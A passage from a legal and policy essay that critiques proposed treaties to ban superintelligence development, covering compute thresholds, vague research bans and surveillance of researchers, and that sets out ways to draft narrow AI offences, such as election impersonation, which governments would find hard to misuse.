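In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". This wording at least includes a mental element. The change could lead to trials at the International Criminal Court, though neither the United States nor China is a member. States could also use force against a project abroad, including military strikes on AI hardware, but normally only as a last resort.

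An earlier version from 2025, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where its writers admit they are "not well-versed in international law". *Article IX* of that version would place auditors from an international agency inside high-risk organisations. The November text gives this job to auditors from the United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from each other's secrets.

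Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt their agreement. World leaders did call for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, responded with *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), which welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions.

### Two simpler proposals

The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. About 68,000 people signed it in late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how. A bill in the US Congress would punish violations of a national ban with up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers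 Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China that would limit only the computation used in training. The idea dates back at least to a 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Finke recommends that the limit apply for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Each government would presumably have to decide how to punish its own companies for exceeding the limit.

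### Capability, computation or activity

| What defines the ban | Example | Can a developer tell in advance what is illegal? | Lawful work it may cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI that could destroy humanity | Rarely, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do | Little, if courts read it strictly |
| Computation | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Yes, by counting | Large but harmless systems |
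| Activity | Research that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence | Often only after the experiment | Ordinary work on efficiency, data and chips |

A ban on superintelligence targets the danger directly, but the word has no agreed definition, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out. That paper uses the word for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A system that designs deadly viruses but cannot draft a contract would not meet this definition, though it might meet MIRI's. A system that outperforms every lawyer, engineer and manager would meet the paper's definition even if it could not defeat humanity's defences.

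It would also be difficult to prove that a company was building superintelligence. The company could say that its next model would fall short of that, and a court could test the claim only once the model was finished. The MIRI draft deals with this problem by requiring everyone to assume that developers who exceed the training limits without authorisation are aiming for superintelligence. This would apply even to a weather institute that trained a forecasting model above those limits without permission. If a parliament copied this rule into criminal law, the institute's staff could face trial for an aim they never had, which would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

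A computation limit works much better as a criminal rule because an engineer can calculate the number of operations before starting. But it is overbroad. The MIRI limit is below the roughly 5×10²⁴ operations used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can already download. The coalition could exempt safe projects such as medical technology, but the developer would have to ask first. Few people could cross the limit by accident, since reaching it would take about two years on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

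### How a fixed limit weakens

Each year, algorithmic progress lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number of operations falls by a factor of *g* every year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the MIRI limit. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will reach the limit in log 100 ÷ log *g* years, which is about four years if *g* is 3 and about one year if *g* is 60. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Scher and colleagues use 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at several times a year, possibly ten or more. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which combines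 trends at different capability levels using subjective weights.

| Yearly reduction (*g*) | Time until the capability takes 10²⁴ operations | Time until it takes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The draft's ban does not apply to runs below 10²⁴ operations. Developers need the inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored buildings.

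These figures assume steady progress, which is unlikely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a single change, the move to the transformer design used in today's language models. It also finds much smaller gains for small training runs, perhaps only 20-fold over ten years at 10¹⁶ operations. The danger may therefore reach home computers later than a simple projection suggests.

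Progress could also accelerate if AI systems do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli also finds that the largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, so treaty drafters can't know how long any limit will last.

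Finke accepts that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI progress. Governments could lower the limit every year, but reducing it threefold each year would take it from 10²⁴ to 10²² in just over four years, and they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A few months is too pessimistic for the example above at the slowest rate. But if the dangerous capability took only twice the computation permitted today, the same rate would close the gap in less than eight months.

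### Which papers, code and conversations

The MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general abilities.

Scientists often can't tell whether they are doing permitted or prohibited research. The transformer began in 2017 as a method for machine translation, which looks like a permitted application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, the sort of advance they want to stop. Under their draft, the inventors might have begun a lawful project that turned into a prohibited one.

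Other ordinary work could also fall under the ban:

- **Papers.** Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data as one of the easier past gains in AI. The draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a paper on cleaning a public dataset might qualify if the gain were large enough.
- **Code.** The draft lists methods for training AI across separate locations if they would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities. Volunteers who pool their computers because they cannot afford a data centre could be writing such code.
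- **Chip designs.** The draft lists more efficient AI chips without setting a minimum improvement, and its definition of AI chips includes the neural processors found in many phones. An engineer who wants a phone's battery to last longer could only argue that the work does not bring ASI closer.
- **Conversations.** States must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing. This duty falls on states, but they would probably pass it on to individuals. A professor who told a student that an idea was worth pursuing might then be encouraging a crime.

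The draft also leaves unclear whether lecturers could keep teaching methods that were public before the agreement.

Researchers could ask the coalition's technical body where the boundary lies, which is a useful protection against vague wording. However, they would have to describe their idea to the authority that might ban it. The head of that body could also move the boundary immediately for up to thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, so a project could become illegal while researchers were working on it.

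### How a government could use a research ban

A scientist who believes the computation limit is too high would want to publish evidence, such as a method that makes a model trained just below the limit far more capable. Developing that method could itself be prohibited, as could a critic's work showing how to evade chip monitoring. A government could therefore prosecute the people best able to show that its policy was failing, and call the prosecution a safety measure.

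Journalists would be only slightly safer. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations to the coalition or a member state, even from criminal charges, but it doesn't protect people who go to a newspaper. None of its articles mentions freedom of expression.

One of the draft's own precedents, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, shows how this can go wrong. The act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the American government used it to obtain a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from unclassified sources and wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy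 rule violates free speech.

A vague treaty ban on AI development could leave open-source developers unsure whether they would be prosecuted for posting training code online. Phil Zimmermann faced the same uncertainty in the United States, which controlled encryption under its arms export rules until 1996. After his free encryption program spread abroad, the federal government investigated him for three years but never charged him.

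Governments could also use a ban to hold back competitors. Developers whose training runs need approval must hand over all their code and data, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse approval. An Indian or French company would need permission from the governments of its two strongest rivals.

The draft would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track their employment, including people in "adjacent areas". Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the reach of this surveillance would depend on how officials interpreted "adjacent". Officials from a researcher's home state may also sit in on the interviews. That could protect the researcher from foreign pressure, or let a repressive government listen to what its critics tell foreigners.

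### The proponents' reply

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the alternative is worse. If training methods keep improving, governments will have to monitor ever smaller computers, which would intrude on far more people than controlling the work of a few thousand specialists. They also point out that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control.

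According to an essay in Persuasion, an international ban would be enforceable because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process. This is a good argument for limits on data centres but a much weaker one for research bans, since two people can work out a new training method on a whiteboard.

If the danger is anywhere near as great as the proponents believe, it could justify a broad ban that forbids some harmless work, because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous work begins. But it is not a reason to make the ban vague, because researchers who want to obey the ban have to know what to avoid, and this becomes more important as the danger grows.

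Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their powers under the agreement for political ends. They consider the present course more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting misuse through multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency.

The draft treaty offers little protection to a researcher accused by her own government. Only states can use its dispute procedure. Decisions of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, require consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself. The inspectors would look for hidden AI projects, and the draft assigns nobody to check whether a government has punished the wrong people.

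## Drafting AI offences that resist misuse

An AI treaty can define its offences narrowly, limit how far other countries must help enforce them, or leave out criminal law and place duties on companies and states instead. Existing treaties already use most of these techniques. Each fixes a particular defect, but a government that wants to prosecute its critics can evade nearly all of them.

### Narrower offences

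A closed list names every offence that a treaty creates, which keeps out catch-all clauses like the one Russia wants. The Hanoi Convention has such a list, though Article 59 of the text published by the Council of the European Union lets parties take stricter measures against the listed offences. A government can also get round the list by adding a speech offence with a four-year maximum sentence to its own law, which brings that offence under the duty to share evidence. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover only the listed offences.

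Brouillette and colleagues recommend that cooperation under national cybercrime laws cover only cyber-dependent crimes. That would exclude online fraud and child sexual abuse material, for which police often need evidence from abroad. Global Partners Digital's ten-point checklist has a better solution. It would generally confine national offences to those in the Budapest Convention, which include both crimes but not false news.

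Requiring a specific intent, meaning a purpose beyond the act itself such as making a dishonest gain, supplies a missing mental element. The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a protected group, and under the Rabat test it matters whether a speaker meant to incite an audience. But a hostile prosecutor can evade the requirement by inferring the purpose from the message. The Hanoi Convention's article on money laundering allows courts to infer intent from "objective factual circumstances". That is sensible when a courier is carrying a suitcase of cash, but in a speech case the main circumstance may be that the accused criticised the army. An AI offence should therefore require some evidence of purpose other than the message itself.

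Advisers disagree about how much intent to require for hacking. ARTICLE 19 wants dishonest intent to be a compulsory requirement. Global Partners Digital prefers a broad offence of unauthorised access without that condition, because a narrower one would leave more invasions of privacy unpunished. For example, a man who reads a former partner's messages out of jealousy might argue that he had no dishonest aim. Global Partners Digital would require only that the person knew the access was unauthorised, as Botswana's 2018 law does. This would protect a researcher who mistook an open server for a public one, but not one who tests a company's AI model against the company's wishes. A separate exception for good-faith research would protect the second researcher and still leave the jealous man liable, so it seems better than either organisation's approach.

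Requiring harm makes an offence less overbroad if the law defines the harm. The Hanoi Convention's fraud article requires a loss of property, which a court can check. For urgent data requests, the convention defines an "emergency" as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". The same words could set the threshold for an AI offence. They would exclude damage to a ministry's reputation, since a ministry is not a natural person. A government could still claim that a report about a protest had put police officers in danger, so the prosecutor should also have to prove that the content itself created the risk.

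### Exceptions

Exceptions protect people whose conduct would otherwise fit an overbroad offence. Brouillette and colleagues want every cybercrime law to include them for journalists, whistleblowers, researchers and anyone else who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. The Hanoi Convention has a compulsory exception for testing in its article on hacking tools, but mostly leaves such protection to states. In a 2026 decision, the European Union welcomed this as flexibility that lets parties avoid criminalising legitimate conduct, but a repressive government can decline to use it.

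Copyright treaties show that states will accept compulsory exceptions. The Berne Convention requires its members to permit quotation, and the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires its members to allow accessible copies of books for blind readers.

Authorities can easily get around an exception for journalists by controlling who counts as one, for instance by refusing to issue a press card. The exception should therefore protect an activity, such as reporting on a matter of public concern, so that it also covers bloggers. An exception for security testing should cover good-faith tests that the system's owner has not authorised, with conditions on how the tester handles private data and reports flaws.

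These protections also have to work before trial, because arrest was the main punishment for many of the Nigerian journalists. Global Partners Digital recommends that only a judge or magistrate be able to order someone to hand over data. The same judge could ask the police why an exception does not apply.

Satire is harder to protect with an exception because good satire can look real. A comedian is safer if the offence itself requires an intent to deceive.

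### A purpose test with schedules

A treaty whose technical definitions describe today's AI exactly will soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids a similar problem with chemicals by separating what it bans from what it monitors.

Under the definitions published by the OPCW, the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Schedules in an annex list the chemicals that are subject to declarations and inspections, but the ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not listed.

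The ban can therefore cover a new poison before anyone lists it. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. No schedule listed Novichok agents then, but using one to kill was already forbidden. Adding them to the schedules took almost 20 months from the first proposal. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change in October 2018 and that the parties adopted it in November 2019. Russia objected at first but changed its position once the others had accepted its own proposed additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, and was the first update to the annex since the treaty took effect in 1997.

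Amending the treaty itself would have been harder. Under Article XV, an amendment fails if any state votes against it. If it passes, every state that voted for it must still ratify it. A technical change to the schedules needs no ratification and normally binds every party after 180 days. The Hanoi Convention has no annex of this kind, and its parties cannot propose amendments until it has been in force for five years.

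An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. It could ban building or supplying an AI system for a listed purpose, such as producing child sexual abuse material, and use a schedule to decide which developers must register and accept inspections. The schedule could set computation thresholds, which states would adjust as training methods improve. A weather institute that exceeded a threshold without registering would have broken a reporting rule, which a regulator could deal with. Someone who built a small model for a forbidden purpose would commit the crime even if the model were far below the threshold.

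Governments could try to misuse the schedules, for example by listing "tools for extremist content". This would be most dangerous where national law adopts changes to them automatically, as Kiribati's act on chemical weapons does, because parliament might never vote on the changes. A treaty can prevent this by letting amendments to its annex change who must report but never what is a crime.

A purpose test can also be too broad for criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* describes how Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox and car doors of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman's thumb was slightly burned. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year prison sentence. An appeals court thought the law's definition could turn every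 kitchen cupboard in America into a weapons cache, but it still upheld her conviction.

In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The majority held that Congress had not meant the law to cover a local assault. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority had rewritten the law and left unclear exactly what it banned. The problem arose because the law banned the use of anything toxic and then exempted good purposes, so any bad purpose was enough for an offence. An AI offence should instead list the forbidden purposes.

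Permitted purposes can also protect the government. The chemical treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian security forces pumped an aerosolised drug into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) excludes such use from law enforcement. Russia voted against it. According to TASS, the Russian envoy objected that the decision did not identify the banned chemicals, although about 10,000 might qualify. The objection is weaker because the decision bans only one way of using the chemicals. If an AI treaty had a general exemption for law enforcement, police could claim that it allowed them to make fake videos of an opposition leader.

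### Duties on companies and states

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires industry to declare certain activities and admit inspectors. The Council of Europe's AI convention imposes duties but creates no crimes. Duties suit loose terms such as "unreasonable risk", which are too vague for a criminal offence.

A hostile government can get round the lack of a criminal offence by putting pressure on companies. If platforms had to prevent "harmful AI content", they might delete whatever a ministry complained about. Companies' duties should therefore cover what they can control without judging the truth of what their customers publish, such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents. States can have duties too. For example, an election authority could be required to publish the locations of polling places in a form voters can easily verify, which would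 make forged notices less effective without punishing anybody.

### Penalties, official claims and review

Limiting the penalties for an offence reduces the damage a government can do by misusing it, though a limit does not make the offence clearer. Brouillette and colleagues and Global Partners Digital both oppose making a sentence heavier merely because the offender used a computer, and the same reasoning applies to the use of AI. ARTICLE 19 would rule out prison for non-commercial copyright infringement.

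The Hanoi Convention requires proportionate penalties but sets no maximum. Other treaties do limit punishment. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, forbids the death penalty and life imprisonment without the possibility of release for crimes committed before the age of 18. An AI treaty could cap prison sentences below four years for all offences of publishing AI-made content, including any that states add themselves. Those added offences would then not count as serious crimes under the Hanoi Convention. Prosecutors could still bring several charges at once or hold the accused for a long time before trial.

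A treaty could also stop governments from presenting added offences as part of their treaty commitments, the way Tunisia did with its false-news article. Each party would file a table matching the treaty offences to sections of its own law, and could not describe any other section as implementing the treaty. Neither the Budapest nor the Hanoi Convention contains this rule, though the Hanoi Convention requires parties to send the UN copies of their money-laundering laws. Officials could still claim at a press conference that the treaty required an added offence, but a judge or foreign diplomat could quickly check the claim against the table.

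Independent review can expose offences that are too broad or that a government uses against critics. The Hanoi Convention requires its parties to supply information about their laws and lets them set up a review body. Statewatch's *EU wants more transparency in implementation of new global cybercrime convention* reports that an EU paper has called for improvements. Reviewers should check whether a country has added speech offences, as well as whether it lacks laws against hacking. Brouillette and colleagues call for public consultation and an independent assessment of the threat before a law exists.

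Governments can weaken a review by controlling who takes part. Besides the proposed limits on what observers may say, Anjum and Abdalla are concerned about how long observers would keep their accreditation. Complaints from individuals are harder to suppress. An optional protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets people take a case to the UN Human Rights Committee, but only if their country has joined the protocol, and the committee cannot enforce its findings.

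### Limits on foreign help

ARTICLE 19 criticises the Budapest Convention for not consistently requiring dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries, before states help one another. The Hanoi Convention leaves this requirement optional for requests for evidence. A compulsory rule would prevent a government from using the treaty to obtain emails about conduct that is legal in the country where a company stores them.

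Dual criminality offers less protection when both countries have the same bad law. A stronger rule would require the facts in the request to meet the treaty's own definition of the offence. Two governments that both punish mockery of their presidents could then still help each other, but neither could demand that help under the treaty.

The Hanoi Convention allows states to refuse politically motivated requests but doesn't oblige them to. The Council of Europe's 1957 extradition convention forbids extradition if the requested state has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. A suspect can rely on a compulsory rule in court, whereas an optional one may leave the decision to a minister who wants good relations with the other country. Even under a compulsory rule, a government friendly to the requesting state can find that no such grounds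 exist, or deport the person under immigration law.

The Hanoi Convention also requires a government that receives evidence from another state to get that state's consent before using it in a different case. The rule should stop prosecutors from obtaining a journalist's emails for a fraud inquiry and then using them to prove sedition, but the sending state may never find out if they do.

### One offence, redrafted

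The drafts below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. They start from the core of China's proposal for the UN protocol, "intentionally spreading false information using AI", and repair it in stages. Each draft has to deal with the same four cases:

- A fraudster clones a daughter's voice and persuades her father to transfer money.
- A comedian publishes a realistic video of a minister apologising for a failed policy.
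- A news site translates a foreign report with AI, misses an error and wrongly announces that a minister has resigned.
- A party worker forges a notice from the election authority telling voters in an opposition district that their polling station has moved.

The starting text covers the comedian, the news site and the party worker. It covers the news site because the site meant to publish, even though it did not mean to mislead anyone. The text may not cover the fraudster, because a private call to one man may not count as "spreading". It therefore applies more clearly to a journalist who makes an honest mistake than to a fraudster.

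**Illustrative draft 1:** *communicating information made with AI, knowing that it is false.*

The news site no longer commits the offence because it did not know about the error. "Communicating" covers the fraudster's call. The party worker still commits the offence, and so does the comedian, who knows that the minister never apologised. The draft still requires a court to decide what is true, and some courts would accept the government's version.

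**Illustrative draft 2:** *using AI to make content that falsely appears to come from a particular person or public body, and communicating it with intent that others believe it to be genuine.*

This version replaces the test of whether the content is true with the narrower test of who produced it. The fraudster and the party worker are both impersonating someone. The news site published under its own name, so it is safe even if its report is wrong. The comedian has a defence, but a prosecutor could use the video's realism as evidence that he meant to deceive. The draft is also too broad, because it would cover a man who fakes a message from a film star as a birthday surprise for his wife.

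**Illustrative draft 3:** *the conduct in draft 2, where the person's purpose is to obtain property dishonestly, or to stop people voting by misleading them about where, when or how to vote.*

The fraudster and the party worker still commit the offence, but the comedian, the news site and the man with the birthday message do not. The offence also no longer covers a fake recording of a prime minister announcing a surrender, however much panic it causes. This is a serious loss, though an offence broad enough to cover such a recording could easily cover political satire too.

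The draft offence still has two unnecessary parts, its references to stolen money and to AI. The Hanoi Convention's fraud article already covers the stolen money, and a notice forged with an ordinary image editor does the same harm as one forged with AI. The final version, a complete article, leaves out both.

**Illustrative draft 4: impersonating an election authority**

1. *Each party shall make it a crime to publish or send content that falsely appears to come from an election authority and gives false information about where, when or how to vote.*
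2. *The person must know that the authority did not issue the content and that the information is false, and must act for the purpose of stopping people from voting.*
3. *The content must create a real risk that a voter who believes it will lose the chance to vote.*
4. *Reporting, satire, research and security testing are not crimes under this article unless the person acts for the purpose in paragraph 2. The prosecutor must prove that purpose, and a court may not infer it from the content alone.*
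5. *The maximum sentence is two years in prison.*
6. *A party may not describe a broader offence as implementing this article.*
7. *Parties must help one another only if the alleged facts meet every condition in paragraphs 1 to 3. They must refuse if they have substantial grounds to believe that a request aims to punish political opinions.*

Only the party worker commits this offence. The fraudster still faces prosecution for fraud, and the comedian and the news site are not liable under the article if courts apply it honestly. A hostile government could still try to misuse it. For example, an election authority it controls might issue a confusing notice, deny having issued it and accuse an activist who had shared it. The activist's best defence would be that she believed the notice was genuine.

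The final offence is so narrow that states may not need it. The Hanoi Convention's forgery article may already cover a fake official notice about where people can vote, if voters who rely on the notice are acting for legal purposes. If so, the new offence would mainly make the law more certain. A government could reasonably leave it out under the British test of whether there is a genuine gap in existing agreements.

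### Will narrow definitions go out of date?

AI offences will become outdated if they depend on a particular technology, as the Hanoi Convention's offence on intimate images probably does. The illustrative election offence should last longer because it depends on impersonation and the risk of a lost vote, whatever software the forger uses.

No list of offences can anticipate every new harm. A state can punish a new harm under its own law without waiting for the treaty to change, but other states might have no duty to help until negotiators agreed on an amendment or protocol, which could take years. That delay could let some offenders escape, but it is probably less harmful than a catch-all offence, which would affect people in every country that joined the treaty.

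### What still helps against bad faith

A government acting in bad faith can ignore a narrow definition or charge its critics with something else, as Tunisia did when it replaced false-news charges with terrorism charges. Some of the techniques help more than others in such a case.

| Technique | Effect at home | Effect on foreign help |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list, specific intent, defined harm, exceptions | Protects the accused only if national law includes the limits and judges apply them | Limits the duty to help, if that duty depends on the treaty's definition |
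| Purpose test with schedules | Stops officials from creating crimes through technical changes, if courts enforce the separation | Gives other states a common test for deciding whether the treaty covers a case |
| Limit on penalties | Shortens the sentence for one charge but does not prevent others | Can keep an added offence below the threshold for a serious crime |
| Ban on false claims about the treaty | Removes an excuse but not the offence | Shows foreign officials that the treaty did not require the offence |
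| Independent review | Brings publicity, which some governments ignore | Gives officials evidence for refusing a request |
| Duties in place of crimes | Avoids a new charge against individuals, but companies remain open to pressure | Creates no new offence that could justify extradition |
| Compulsory dual criminality and refusal | None | Lets courts in the requested country block help |

A treaty's limits on an offence would constrain national law more firmly if the treaty made its definition a maximum as well as a minimum. A country that criminalised election impersonation could then not define the crime more broadly than the treaty does. Article 21 of the Hanoi Convention instead leaves the description of offences and defences to national law. Even a maximum would depend on judges being willing to rule against their government.

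Limits on foreign help are more reliable because a different government applies them. They can protect an exile, or a writer whose emails are on a server in a country with independent courts, but not a blogger if the police already have both the blogger and their phone.

### Will strict safeguards keep governments out?

A treaty that only careful governments join will not help to investigate scams run from other countries. This is the strongest reason for accepting weaker safeguards, and the Hanoi Convention gives some idea of which safeguards governments will tolerate. In *The final call*, Walker and Oliveira (2024) report that many countries mainly wanted to collect and share electronic evidence, and that they got the wide scope they wanted. Iran let the treaty pass after failing to remove its human rights provisions, and Russia intends to ratify it despite its complaints.

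However, most of the Hanoi Convention's safeguards are optional or depend on national law, so this does not show that the same governments would accept compulsory ones. Some governments would probably stay out of a stricter AI treaty, as Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention.

Negotiators can reduce that risk by choosing safeguards that do not slow down ordinary investigations. A duty to refuse political requests should rarely affect police looking for a fraudster, so a government that mainly wants help with fraud would lose little by accepting it. Negotiators could also reserve the fastest forms of help for states that accept independent review. If a government still stayed out of the treaty, others could ask for its help case by case. That would be slower, and some fraudsters would escape, but the treaty would not oblige other countries to help that government pursue its critics.
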